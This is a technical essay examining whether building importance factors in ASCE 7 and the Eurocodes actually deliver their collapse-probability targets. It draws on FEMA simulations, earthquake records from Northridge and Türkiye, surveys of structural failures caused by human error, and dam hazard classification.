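The 2016 edition of ASCE 7 allows a 10 per cent chance of collapse in Categories I and II, 5 per cent in Category III and 2.5 per cent in Category IV. *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a help page from the structural software maker ideCAD, lists these targets and a second set for the failure of a component or its anchorage.

One can derive both sets from the importance factors. Suppose that a factor F raises the shaking at which the building collapses in the same proportion, and that the dispersion is 0.6. If the Category II probability is 10 per cent, which is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, the new probability is

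P = Φ(−(1.28 + ln(F)/0.6))

The component targets start at 25 per cent, so their calculation uses 0.67 instead of 1.28. The table compares the results with the targets and with earlier values, which come from Hamburger (2010) for collapse and from ideCAD for components.

| | Category II | Category III (factor 1.25) | Category IV (factor 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, earlier target | 10% | 6% | 3% |
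| Collapse, 2016 target | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Collapse, calculated from the factor | 10% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Component failure, earlier target | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Component failure, 2016 target | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Component failure, calculated from the factor | 25% | 14.8% | 8.9% |

All four 2016 targets for the higher categories agree with the calculation after rounding, but the earlier targets fit less well. ideCAD's list of the earlier targets already gives 2.5 per cent for collapse in Category IV, while Hamburger gives 3 per cent. Both give 6 per cent for Category III. The change from 10 to 9 per cent for components most strongly suggests that the targets were calculated, because a committee choosing an acceptable risk would be unlikely to make such a small change.

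The factors are older than the published targets, so the most likely explanation is that somebody calculated the reliability the existing factors would achieve under simple assumptions and adopted the results as targets. This is an inference from the numbers, and a committee may also have had other reasons. If it is right, the agreement between factors and targets is not evidence that either is well chosen. ideCAD describes the earlier values as "notional" and says that neither experience nor in-depth analysis had validated them.

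The match also depends on the dispersion. Getting from 10 to 2.5 per cent would require a factor of only 1.4 if the dispersion were 0.5, but 1.72 if it were 0.8. The more doubtful assumption is that a building designed for 50 per cent more force can survive 50 per cent stronger shaking.

### Fifty per cent more strength in simulated earthquakes

FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) tests that assumption. Its engineers analysed about 800 models of buildings with timber walls, steel braced frames, steel moment frames (which resist sideways force through stiff joints) or concrete walls. Most of the models represent plausible designs rather than buildings the engineers actually designed. For typical buildings, they estimated the probability of collapse at the strengths corresponding to factors of 1.0 (Category II) and 1.5 (Category IV).

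FEMA compares 31 typical buildings at the lower boundary of what it calls very high seismicity, a level of shaking close to the design values for Charleston, South Carolina. With the ordinary design, 24 met their target of 10 per cent, while 19 met the 2.5 per cent target with the Category IV design. The table shows six of the buildings. Its last column gives the increase in the adjusted collapse margin ratio, which measures how much stronger the shaking must be to make the building collapse.

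| Building | Collapse probability, Category II design | Collapse probability, Category IV design | Increase in collapse margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber apartments, 1 storey | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Timber, 3 storeys, counting only structural walls | 8.2% | 2.8% | 24% |
| Steel braced frame, 4 storeys | 4.0% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Steel moment frame, 3 storeys | 9.1% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Concrete walls, 8 storeys | 12.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
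| Concrete walls, 12 storeys | 6.7% | 3.5% | 10% |
| **What the targets assume** | **10%** | **2.5%** | **50%** |

The targets imply that a factor of 1.5 divides the collapse probability by four, but the reduction was smaller for all 31 buildings. The probability was divided by about 1.5 for a nine-storey steel moment frame and by about 3.5 for some of the timber buildings, with the rest in between. The buildings that met the Category IV target generally had a collapse probability well below 10 per cent even in their ordinary design. Under Elms's 1980 rule, a factor of 1.5 divides the failure probability by 13, but that is the probability that a beam fails in a severe earthquake, which can happen without a collapse.

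The main reason is probably that a tall or flexible building collapses when it leans too far, and extra strength hardly changes how far it can lean. In FEMA's models, both strong and weak steel braced frames collapsed when one storey had moved sideways by 9.5 to 10 per cent of its height. FEMA gives the same explanation for why collapse becomes more likely where the ground shakes harder, even though the code requires proportionally stronger buildings there. In low timber buildings, partitions and wall finishes provide much of the real resistance. The importance factor doesn't increase their strength, so total resistance rises by much less than 50 per cent.

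Even these reductions come partly from an assumption, because FEMA sets the total dispersion partly by risk category and its results imply a lower value for Category IV. For the one-storey apartments, the dispersion falls from about 0.55 to 0.48. With the same dispersion for both designs, the collapse probability would fall only from 0.7 to about 0.6 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the assumed dispersion. On the same basis, the Category IV probability for the eight-storey concrete building would be about 9 per cent instead of 7.3. A lower dispersion may well be reasonable, since important buildings usually get more careful design and inspection, but the resulting improvement comes from that care and not from the extra strength.

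FEMA concludes that buildings that just meet the 10 per cent target would come closer to the 2.5 per cent target with a factor of 1.8 for timber buildings of three to five storeys and 2.1 for steel and concrete buildings. This estimate assumes that further increases in strength would raise the collapse margin proportionally, although the first 50 per cent increase did not. If added strength kept raising the margin of the three-storey steel moment frame in the table as little as before, the frame would need a factor of roughly 2.2 or 2.3. For some of the concrete buildings, adding strength alone might never be a sensible way to reach the 2.5 per cent target.

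### Location matters more than the category

The simulations also show that collapse becomes more likely where the ground shakes harder. For the eight-storey concrete building in Category IV, the probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake for its site is 7.3 per cent at the boundary of very high seismicity, 17.7 per cent where the design shaking is 1.5 times as strong, and 30 per cent where it is twice as strong. An ordinary building of the same kind at the boundary has a probability of 12.2 per cent. A hospital where the design shaking is twice as strong is therefore more than twice as likely to collapse as an office block at the boundary, although both comply with the code.

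None of the 31 Category IV designs met the 2.5 per cent target when shaking was twice the boundary level. Shaking in San Bernardino, California, is almost exactly twice the boundary level for low buildings and more than three times the boundary level for taller ones. About 43 million people in the United States and its territories live or work in regions above the boundary.

Where the shaking is twice the boundary level, the solution FEMA outlines would multiply the ordinary design force by about 1.5 for low buildings and 1.7 for taller ones. That is as much as the importance factor adds for a hospital, but it would only bring an ordinary building back to its own target. Near a fault, the ground can also move in a few large pulses. FEMA estimates that offsetting this effect in timber apartments of three to five storeys would take about 30 per cent more design force, which is more than the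 25 per cent increase from Category II to Category III.

The accuracy of these probabilities is debatable. FEMA made three more detailed models of a nine-storey steel moment frame after reviewers questioned the poor results for that type of frame. At the boundary, the detailed model gave a 5.6 per cent chance of collapse, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for the simplified ones. At twice the boundary shaking, the figures were 8.1 per cent and 36 to 37 per cent. The new frames were stronger, and their modelling assumed, based on very few tests, that the columns and joints could bend further.

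However, the detailed study gives little support for the importance factor. FEMA tested one Category IV version of that frame at twice the boundary shaking and found a collapse probability of 8.0 per cent, almost the same as for the ordinary version. A single frame proves little, but the result fits the pattern that extra design strength has a weak effect.

Earlier work was more favourable to the code. Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology*, found that the structural systems the code allows generally provide the intended safety against collapse, with some exceptions. FEMA notes that this evaluation used a dispersion of 0.5 for steel moment frames, while FEMA's own evaluation usually used 0.6, and that some of the frames and concrete walls FEMA evaluated would have passed with the lower value. The Applied Technology Council also reports, in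 *Report Highlights*, that modern low buildings have generally collapsed much less often in real earthquakes than the 10 per cent the code allows. The absolute probabilities may therefore be too high. The comparison between the two designs is more reliable, because most modelling errors affect both.

### From one earthquake to the yearly risk

A conditional probability leaves out how often the earthquake happens, so engineers combine it with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking at or above each strength. Over a limited range, this frequency is usually roughly proportional to the strength raised to the power −k. If the shaking that a building can survive rises by a factor F and the dispersion stays the same, the yearly probability of collapse falls by a factor of F^k. Multiplying the strength of the design earthquake by F is equivalent to making its return period F^k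 times as long.

This table gives the return periods that correspond to the importance factors in EN 1998, starting from 475 years for an ordinary building. The middle column uses the exponent of 3 on which the factors in the new Eurocode 8 are based.

| Importance factor | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 years | 240 years | 190 years |
| 1.2 | 680 years | 820 years | 990 years |
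| 1.4 | 930 years | 1,300 years | 1,800 years |
| 1.5 | 1,070 years | 1,600 years | 2,400 years |

The first-generation factor of 1.4 for hospitals therefore protected against a 1,300-year earthquake only where k was 3. In a region with infrequent earthquakes, k may be nearer 2, and the same factor then protects only against a 930-year earthquake, so two hospitals with the same importance factor can have quite different levels of safety.

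The factor reduces the risk of collapse less if added strength helps as little as it did in FEMA's models. For a standard American building with a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, a factor of 1.5 would cut that chance to 0.44 per cent with k = 2 and 0.30 per cent with k = 3 if it raised the shaking the building could survive by the full 50 per cent. If it raised that shaking by only 15 per cent, as it did for the three-storey steel frame, the chance would fall to about 0.76 or 0.66 per cent. That is a reduction of between a quarter and a third, compared with the more than half predicted by the simple theory.

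ASCE 43, the American standard for the earthquake design of nuclear facilities, starts with a target for the yearly probability of failure instead of a fixed factor, and computes the margin from that target and the slope of the local hazard curve. Under the power law, dividing the yearly probability by ten requires a factor of 10^(1/k), which is 3.2 with k = 2, 2.2 with k = 3 and 1.8 with k = 4. A fixed factor of 2.2 would therefore leave too little margin at a site with k = 2 and more than necessary at a site with k = 4. Computing the margin takes more work and still relies on an assumption about how strength affects failure, but meeting the target then means the same yearly probability of failure at every site.

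Engineers calculated one set of importance factors in ASCE 7, those for tsunami loads, from target reliabilities. The standard added rules for tsunamis in 2016, and Chock, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Target Structural Reliability Analysis for Tsunami Hydrodynamic Loads*, determined factors that agree with the target reliabilities for extraordinary loads such as earthquakes. They simulated structural members under gravity and tsunami loads, with random values for the water forces and the members' strength. Since they took the targets from the earthquake rules, the tsunami factors are only as well founded as those targets. Still, a later committee can see how the factors follow from the targets and recalculate them if the targets change.

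### Repair costs and closure

Collapse may be the wrong test for many Category IV buildings. FEMA points out that hospitals and fire stations mainly need to keep working after the design earthquake, which is two thirds as strong as the maximum considered earthquake. FEMA would keep the 2.5 per cent collapse target for buildings whose collapse could harm people outside, such as plants that store toxic or explosive materials, and consider a different target for the rest.

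Another FEMA method, P-58, estimates damage short of collapse. STRUCTURE magazine's *Resilient Design and Risk Assessment using FEMA P-58 Analysis* explains that it predicts repair cost, repair time and danger to occupants for a particular building. The engineer simulates how the building moves in an earthquake, estimates the resulting damage to each component, and adds up the repair costs and times.

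HB Risk Group's *Expected Performance of New Building Code Compliant Buildings* (2018), slides from a consultancy that specialises in such studies, applies the method to an eight-storey office building. For an ordinary design, it estimates repair costs of 10 to 80 per cent of the building's value and a closure of more than a year and a half, apparently after the rarer of the two earthquakes it considers. The Category IV version used factors of 1.5 for both the frame and the equipment, and limited each storey's sideways movement to 1 per cent. After the design earthquake, its repairs would cost about 5 to 20 per cent of the building's value and it would close for about 7 months. After the rarer earthquake, the estimates are 10 to 45 per cent and 7 to 12 months.

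The stricter design clearly reduces the damage, but a seven-month closure would still defeat the purpose of a hospital's importance factor, which is to keep the hospital open. The example is a single office building, so it can't show how a hospital would perform. It does suggest that rules for strength, stiffness and equipment together may not keep a building open, and that the improvement is not due only to the factor of 1.5 on the frame.

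P-58 results are also sensitive to modelling. Vidmar, Almeter and colleagues (2020), in *Advances to the FEMA-P58 Methodology for Resilient BRBF Design*, studied a five-storey office building in San Francisco with steel braces that can stretch and shorten without buckling. Using the assumptions of an earlier FEMA study, they got an average repair cost of 55 per cent of the building's value after the maximum considered earthquake. With more detailed models of the frame and braces, and a more realistic design, they got 25 per cent. Most of the difference came from the estimate of how far the building would still lean afterwards, since owners usually have to demolish a building that leans too much. Two of the four researchers worked for a company that makes these braces, so independent confirmation would be useful.

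Making the joints between the beams and columns around the braces rigid helps to pull the building upright again. This change reduced the average repair cost from 25 to 10 per cent without increasing the design force.

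## What earthquakes and failure surveys show

Real earthquakes provide a check on these simulations, though few hospitals built to higher standards have experienced strong shaking. Most of those that have did not collapse, but many could not stay open. Surveys of structural failures raise a different doubt about higher factors, because they attribute most failures to mistakes that load factors are not meant to cover.

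### Olive View in 1994

Olive View, one of two Los Angeles hospitals lost in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, reopened in a new building more than 15 years later. The new building's structural engineer, Richard Troy, said in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Like a Battleship,’ Olive View Is Built to Ride Waves* that he was very conscious of what had happened to the old one. He gave the upper floors 1,200 feet of steel walls and designed the frame for a ground acceleration of 69 per cent of gravity.

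The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake of 17 January 1994 shook the building harder than that. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), sensors recorded a horizontal acceleration nearly equal to gravity at ground level and 2.3 times gravity at the roof, among the most severe motions yet recorded in or next to an engineered structure. The structural damage was minor.

But pipes inside the building broke, and the leaking water forced staff to move patients out. The Los Angeles Times article *Hospital Staffers Recall Terror of Sylmar Quake* describes this as minor water damage and says the hospital closed for less than two days. The city needed the hospital most during that time. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 18 hospitals in the county had closed floors, wings or whole buildings and transferred 719 patients, and that only 300 critical care beds were available. Two days after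 the earthquake, Olive View was the only one that had reopened, and it was taking patients on a limited scale.

The building is good evidence that engineers can design a hospital to withstand extreme shaking, but it offers little support for the importance factor of 1.5, because Troy's design went well beyond an ordinary frame designed for 1.5 times the usual forces. Peak acceleration is also an imperfect measure of how severely an earthquake tests a building. Shakal, Huang and Darragh (1996), in *Interpretation of Significant Ground-Response and Structure Strong Motions*, noted that some sites with high recorded accelerations in this earthquake had only moderate damage.

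### Hospitals built before and after the 1973 rules

*Seismic Safety in California Hospitals* (Tokas, 2019) gives a larger comparison. After the earthquake, inspectors put red tags on buildings that people had to leave because of structural damage, yellow tags on those with restricted use, and green tags on the rest. The table covers all the buildings at 23 hospital sites, grouped by whether they came under the hospital safety law that took effect in March 1973.

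| | Built before the law (51 buildings) | Built under the law (31 buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Yellow tag | 17 (33%) | 1 (3%) |
| Green tag | 22 (43%) | 30 (97%) |
| Major nonstructural damage | 31 (61%) | 7 (23%) |

The choice of sites exaggerates the contrast in structural damage between old and newer buildings. The table includes only sites with at least one red or yellow tag, and since 29 of the 30 tagged buildings were old, nearly every site qualified because an old building was damaged. As a crude correction, leaving out one tagged old building for each of 22 sites lowers the tagged share of old buildings from 57 per cent to about 24 per cent, which is still far above the 3 per cent for newer ones. The selection also has an advantage, because old and new buildings at the same site went through similar shaking.

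We cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the importance factor, because the law also required special detailing and state design reviews and inspections. The earthquake code for all buildings improved in the same years, and the newer hospitals had had less time to decay. Tokas, an official of the state agency that enforces the law, gives much of the credit to the reviews and inspections. He also argues that proper enforcement makes up for the lower strength that the state now accepts in some older hospitals. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it fits FEMA's simulations, in which strength alone had a weak effect.

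Comparing hospitals with offices built in the same years and shaken equally hard would remove the differences in age and general code, but it would not separate the effect of the importance factor from that of the state's inspections. That would require buildings that differ only in design strength, which no city builds.

There are also too few cases. With no red tags among 31 buildings, the true rate for such buildings in similar earthquakes could still be as high as 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Researchers would need roughly 400 hospital buildings that had each gone through shaking as strong as the maximum considered earthquake to tell whether the chance of collapse at that strength was the target of 2.5 per cent or the 5 per cent in some of FEMA's models. Observed performance can quickly reveal a bad design rule, as it did in the 1971 earthquake, but it can hardly distinguish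 a factor of 1.25 from one of 1.5.

The main result of Northridge was a programme for old hospitals. A 1989 state inventory, cited in the California Code, had found that over 83 per cent of hospital beds were in buildings that did not comply with the 1973 rules, and 26 per cent were in buildings with a significant risk of collapse. Five weeks after the earthquake, legislators introduced a bill that required owners to strengthen or vacate the most dangerous buildings by 2008 and, by 2030, to ensure that every acute-care building could keep working after a major earthquake. The state later moved the first deadline to 2025, because many more buildings needed work than expected and hospitals were short of money. It also created a less demanding category for older buildings, which should limit damage enough for them to return to use, though more slowly than a new hospital. The JCSS similarly sets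 lower targets for existing buildings.

### Base-isolated hospitals in Türkiye

Two earthquakes of about magnitude 7.8 and 7.6 struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023, nine hours apart. They tested base isolation, which adds margin by reducing the load on a building instead of raising its strength. A base-isolated building stands on bearings that let the ground move beneath it, so less of the shaking reaches the frame and its contents. In the common friction pendulum type, the building slides on shallow dishes and its weight brings it back to the centre.

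Qu, Wang and colleagues surveyed five seismically isolated and seven ordinary hospitals in the affected provinces and related their condition to the shaking each had experienced. The isolated hospitals generally met the goal of immediate occupancy, and their ceilings, pipes and equipment fared better than those in the ordinary hospitals. The ordinary concrete hospitals built after 2001 met their design goal of not collapsing. *The resilience of medical facilities during the Kahramanmaras Earthquake* reports a separate inspection of seven hospitals, which found that some without isolation had partly or completely collapsed.

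The number of base-isolated hospitals that the earthquakes really tested is uncertain. *Seismic performance assessment of base isolation systems in five hospitals* counts nine within 50 kilometres of the ruptured fault, while *Performance of 8 Base-Isolated Hospitals During 06.02.2023 Earthquakes in Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye* (2024) counts 12 near the two earthquakes. Some of the hospitals that performed well were only mildly shaken. A hospital in Adana had no damage, according to *Performance of a Seismically Isolated Building in the Earthquakes of February 6* (2025), but it was 158 kilometres from the first epicentre, and the shaking at the hospital was just strong enough to move its bearings.

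The comparison has the same weakness as the Californian one, because base-isolated hospitals tend to be recent, expensive and carefully supervised. It is still the best field evidence that a hospital can stay usable after severe shaking, and it favours changing the type of structure over applying a larger importance factor to an ordinary frame.

### Why a strong building can still close

In the Californian table, the share of buildings with a red or yellow tag falls from 57 to 3 per cent, a factor of about 18. The share with major nonstructural damage falls from 61 to 23 per cent, a factor of less than three. The *Program Overview* from HCAI, the agency that now runs the state's hospital programme, also reports damage to pipes, equipment and other nonstructural parts, even in hospitals that complied with the law. In Chile in 2010 and Christchurch in 2011, most hospital frames stood, but hospitals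 lost some services because of damage to ceilings, water and power.

A strong frame does little to protect equipment and pipes bolted to the floors or hung from the ceilings, and it can make damage to them worse. A strong, stiff building sways less, which protects its walls and glass, but it passes sharp accelerations on to whatever is attached to it. At Olive View, the roof's acceleration was more than twice the ground's. Whether a tank or sprinkler pipe stays in place then depends on its own brackets and joints.

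A hospital also needs many things to work at once. Suppose it can stay open only if its frame and nine services, such as power, water, oxygen and lifts, all survive, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving. The hospital then has a 60 per cent chance of staying open. Making the frame almost certain to survive raises that to only 63 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that structural damage from the Northridge earthquake shut six hospitals and medical buildings, while more than a dozen hospitals had serious failures of gas, oxygen, sewage, water or emergency generators. Most of these problems were in buildings built before 1973. The chairman of the state's Seismic Safety Commission called the hospitals' performance unacceptable.

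American engineers are now trying to write rules that directly address a building's function. They want designers to aim for a stated time to functional recovery, the point at which a damaged building can again serve its basic purpose. Congress asked for work on this in 2018, and two federal agencies, NIST and FEMA, responded with a report that made seven recommendations. The International Code Council's list of them includes designing new buildings and strengthening old ones to meet recovery goals, and doing the same for the water, power and other networks that buildings depend on. These networks matter for hospitals, because even an undamaged hospital cannot work for long without water from outside.

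These ideas have not yet reached the building code. A committee under the Building Seismic Safety Council, which writes the earthquake recommendations that ASCE 7 usually follows, has been defining design criteria for functional recovery. According to the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, the council planned to publish the new recommendations in 2026 and expected ASCE 7 to adopt them in 2028 and the International Building Code in 2030. If the criteria are adopted, a code could grade buildings by how long they may stay closed, perhaps hours for an emergency department and months for an office. Such limits would be closer to the purpose of Category IV than an importance factor applied to the frame, but designers would find it harder to prove that a building meets them, since recovery also depends on repair crews, spare parts and the state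 of the town.

### Most failures involve a mistake

Earthquakes test buildings against a load the designer expected, but most structural failures happen in other ways. In the classic survey, a Swiss study titled *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), Matousek and Schneider examined 800 failures from insurance companies' files and concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them.

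Later surveys agree that error is the main cause, though the share varies. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of failures to human error. *Structural safety* (Terwel, 2014) puts the share due to faults in design and construction at 80 to 85 per cent. *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* (Frühwald) found that designers caused about half of the failures and people on site about a quarter, while the quality and production of the wood accounted for only about 11 per cent.

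The percentages depend on where the cases come from. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three Dutch collections totaling 741 cases. The percentages in the table are based only on cases where the type of error is known.

| | Newspaper reports | Confidential reports | Arbitration awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Design error | 16% | 65% | 34% |
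| Construction error | 43% | 35% | 33% |
| Both | 16% | – | 23% |
| Error in use | 8% | – | 3% |
| Faulty material | – | – | 6% |
| Force majeure and other | 17% | – | 1% |

Most people who report confidentially are building inspectors and engineers, who see drawings and find design errors before anything collapses. Parties go to arbitration when they think somebody is to blame, so few arbitration cases involve storms. Insurance files, such as those in the Swiss study, may have a similar bias. The newspaper cases are less selected for blame, but about 83 per cent of the failures with a known cause still involved a mistake.

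Ren and colleagues also object to these surveys because investigators often stop once they have found an error, without asking whether a tight budget or a confused division of work made it likely. For example, the roof of the FC Twente football stadium collapsed during construction in 2011, killing two people. Workers had begun on the finishing structure before the main frame was complete, essential connecting bars were missing, and someone had removed temporary braces to put up safety nets. The Dutch Safety Board traced these errors to a tight schedule, unclear responsibilities and misplaced trust between firms that had built an earlier extension together without trouble.

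Margins can be useful even if human error causes most failures. If they worked perfectly against storms and weak steel, every remaining failure would be due to error. The surveys also leave out buildings where spare strength kept a mistake from causing a failure. Terwel and colleagues quote an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, while the newspaper collection has about 24 failures a year. Inspectors catch many mistakes and newspapers miss many failures, but the gap is so wide that margins have probably prevented a good number of failures too. The Canadian engineer D. E. Allen, whom Ren and colleagues quote, thought safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". That may be true of the failures that happened, but it does not follow that safety factors are ineffective against most errors.

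### Whether errors change the best margin

Köhler's case for leaving gross errors out of the choice of margin holds only if extra strength hardly affects the failures they cause. One can test how much depends on this condition. Let q be the share of buildings with an undetected error, P₀ the yearly failure probability of a sound building and P₁ that of a building with an error. The total is

P = (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁

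The best margin depends only on how fast P falls as strength p increases:

−dP/dp = −(1 − q) dP₀/dp − q dP₁/dp

If P₁ does not depend on strength, the last term is zero and errors matter only through the factor 1 − q. If P₁ falls as strength increases, the last term can be larger than the first even when errors are rare, because a weakened building is on a steeper part of the curve.

The table applies this to the earlier cost example with the steadier load, a combined dispersion of 0.34 and a failure that costs as much as the building. In both cases, one building in ten has an undetected error. In the first case, the error removes 30 per cent of the strength. In the second, a building with an error starts with the same failure probability, about 0.5 per cent a year, but extra strength doesn't change it. These rates are much higher than those of real buildings, so only the comparison between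 the columns is informative.

| | Error removes 30% of strength | Strength has no effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures in buildings with errors | 79% | 79% |
| Change in the best margin because of errors | 14% higher | 1% lower |
| Fall in failure probability from 10% more strength | 59% | 14% |
| Fall in failure probability from halving the errors | 38% | 38% |
| Extra strength if failure costs ten times as much | 23% | 20% |

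Köhler is right under his own condition. But a survey result attributing 79 per cent of failures to error fits both columns equally well, and the columns lead to opposite advice. Adding 10 per cent to the strength does more good than halving the number of errors in the first column, but much less in the second. Terwel and colleagues sort failures by who erred and at what stage, whereas telling the columns apart depends on how much strength each error took away.

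Individual cases suggest that both kinds are common. The Twente roof is an example of the second kind, since no consequence factor could have replaced the missing bars. The timber failures Frühwald studied are more mixed. The largest group, 41.5 per cent, came from weak or absent strength design. A larger margin could save some of those structures if the designer had underestimated a load by a fifth, but few of them if nobody had done the calculation.

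The last row of the table matters most for grading by consequence. Modest errors justify a larger margin in every class, but they raise the increment between classes only from 20 to 23 per cent. The possibility of such errors is therefore a reason to strengthen both barns and hospitals, but only a slight reason to widen the gap between their margins.

### Grading the checks as well as the strength

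Fewer errors mean fewer failures in both columns, so stricter checking is the safer choice when nobody knows which kind of error dominates. The annex to EN 1990 that contains the consequence factors also sets three levels of design supervision and three levels of inspection during construction.

| Reliability class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|
| RC1 | The person who prepared it | The builder |
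| RC2 | Someone else in the same organisation | The builder's organisation, under its own procedures |
| RC3 | A different organisation | A third party |

According to a note in the annex, quality measures of this kind are normally preferable to the factor of 1.1 in RC3. The committee therefore did not intend the factor alone to produce the whole difference in reliability between the classes. This only partly answers the complaint that the factor is too small to raise β by 0.5, because calculations of β leave out human error. Better checking raises the calculated index only if it also reduces the ordinary variation in strength.

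Outside checking can find errors that the original team misses. Five balconies of a new apartment building in Maastricht collapsed in 2003 and killed two people. The builders had made the lowest slab thinner to save money, which left the small concrete ridge under a column without proper support. Workers noticed cracks during construction, and someone added a steel support, but nobody investigated further. A court fined the responsible engineer €22,500 for not having the ridge detail adequately checked. An independent inspector with the power to stop the work might well have acted on the cracks. But neither the Dutch databases nor the Swiss survey measures how many failures a third-party check prevents, so the Eurocode levels are based on judgment, as the factors are.

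Other industries rely on graded checking even more, because much of what they build is software. A program with a wrong instruction fails whenever it reaches that instruction, and engineers can't compensate by adding material, as they can by using thicker steel in a structure. In aviation, engineers classify each function by the worst effect of its failure. The class determines a development assurance level from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, a level A program must satisfy 71 objectives for planning, review and testing, compared with 26 for level D. At higher levels, people independent of the developers must verify more of the work. Aviation rules also set numerical limits, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but engineers apply them mainly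 to hardware, whose failure rates they can measure.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, combines the two approaches. It has four safety integrity levels, and engineers choose one according to how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. For functions that run continuously, level 1 allows a dangerous failure rate of up to 1 in 100,000 per hour, and each higher level divides that limit by ten, the same step as in the Nordic table of 1978. As well as calculating the failure rate, the developer must use stricter methods of specification, testing and independent assessment at higher levels, because the calculation covers random component faults but not design mistakes.

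## How dam design scales with the people downstream

EN 1990 states that dams and nuclear plants may need provisions beyond the ordinary Eurocodes. A dam failure can kill thousands of people downstream. When South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania failed in 1889, the flood killed more than 2,200. The number of people in danger can also rise long after construction, as towns grow into the valley below.

Dam engineers have two ways of matching a dam's safety margins to the consequences of its failure. In the older one, they assign the dam to a class, which determines the flood and earthquake it must withstand. In the newer one, they estimate the yearly risk to life and compare it with a limit.

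### American hazard classes

FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013) recommends sorting American dams, which then numbered more than 88,000, into three classes. The class depends on the harm a failure would cause, regardless of the dam's condition. Only incremental harm counts, which is the damage a failure would add to what the same flood would cause if the dam held.

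| Hazard potential | Harm if the dam fails | Inflow design flood |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No deaths expected, small losses, mostly the owner's | 100-year flood |
| Significant | No deaths expected, but economic or environmental damage or loss of vital services | 1,000-year flood |
| High | One or more deaths expected | Probable maximum flood |

The inflow design flood is the largest flood into the reservoir that the dam must pass safely. Over a century, the chance of a larger flood is about 63 per cent for a low-hazard dam and 10 per cent for a significant-hazard dam. For a high-hazard dam, it should be close to zero.

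These classes don't distinguish between one death and many. A dam above a single farmhouse has the same design flood as a dam above a city, whereas building codes usually require hundreds of occupants before a hall moves up a category. This means nobody has to decide how many deaths justify a stronger dam. If the probable maximum flood really were a maximum, a dam designed for it would need no extra margin against floods, even above a city.

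The classes developed much as the importance factors did. In 1964 Franklin Snyder, an Army Corps engineer, proposed design floods based on a dam's height, storage and potential for damage. The Corps used a similar provisional system to screen the country's dams between 1978 and 1981, and many states then adopted it permanently. Federal guidelines issued in 1979 recommended a design flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded wherever lives were at stake, and many engineers took this to mean the probable maximum flood. FEMA now advises against classifying dams by size, because a small dam above a town can do more harm if it fails than a huge one in a wilderness.

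An owner can justify a smaller design flood by showing that a dam failure during any larger flood would add little to the damage. This often applies to a small reservoir on a large river. For high-hazard dams, FEMA recommends a design flood no smaller than the 500-year flood.

### How engineers estimate a maximum flood

Engineers calculate the probable maximum flood from the probable maximum precipitation, the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration at a given place and time of year. They collect the worst storms on record in the region, including those that missed the river basin but could have hit it on a different track. They then multiply each storm's rainfall by the ratio of the most moisture the air could hold in that season to the moisture it held during the storm. If a storm dropped 300 millimetres and the air could have held 1.5 times as much moisture,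 the storm counts as 450 millimetres. Engineers base the estimate on the largest of these scaled values, then use a computer model of the basin, with the soil already wet, to convert the rain into a flood.

This "maximum" still involves some judgment about probability. The Canadian Dam Association's *Dam Safety Guidelines* (2013) combine the greatest spring rain with a 100-year snow accumulation, and the greatest snow accumulation with a 100-year rainstorm, then use the worse result. They do not combine the two extremes, because expecting both at once would be unreasonable.

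The estimates also vary considerably with the method. According to FEMA, studies of single sites often estimate 5 to 25 per cent less rain than the national reports, and a few estimate less than half as much. Climate change raises the estimates, and FEMA cites research suggesting increases of about 10 per cent every few decades.

### Canadian dams and mine waste

Canada has more classes for loss of life. Ouranos (2023), a Canadian climate research consortium, reports that most provinces have laws that draw on or mirror the Canadian Dam Association's guidelines. The table compares the guidelines' traditional design events with those in the 2020 *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*. Tailings are the ground rock left over from mining, which companies often store wet behind dams.

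| Class | Expected deaths | Canadian design flood | Canadian design earthquake | Tailings standard, flood and earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 100-year | 100-year | 200-year |
| Significant | Unspecified | 100- to 1,000-year | 100- to 1,000-year | 1,000-year |
| High | Up to 10 | One third of the way from the 1,000-year flood to the probable maximum | 2,475-year | 2,475-year |
| Very high | Up to 100 | Two thirds of the way | Halfway from the 2,475-year to the 10,000-year or maximum credible earthquake | 5,000-year |
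| Extreme | More than 100 | Probable maximum flood | 10,000-year or maximum credible earthquake | 10,000-year |

Serious environmental, cultural or economic losses can also put a dam in a higher class. The maximum credible earthquake is an estimate of the worst shaking possible at the site, so it has no return period.

The Canadian Dam Association chose an earthquake with a 2,475-year return period for the High class to match the national building code. A dam whose failure could kill ten people is therefore designed for an earthquake about as rare as the one used for ordinary buildings. However, the association asks for the mean estimate of the shaking, while the code's maps give the median.

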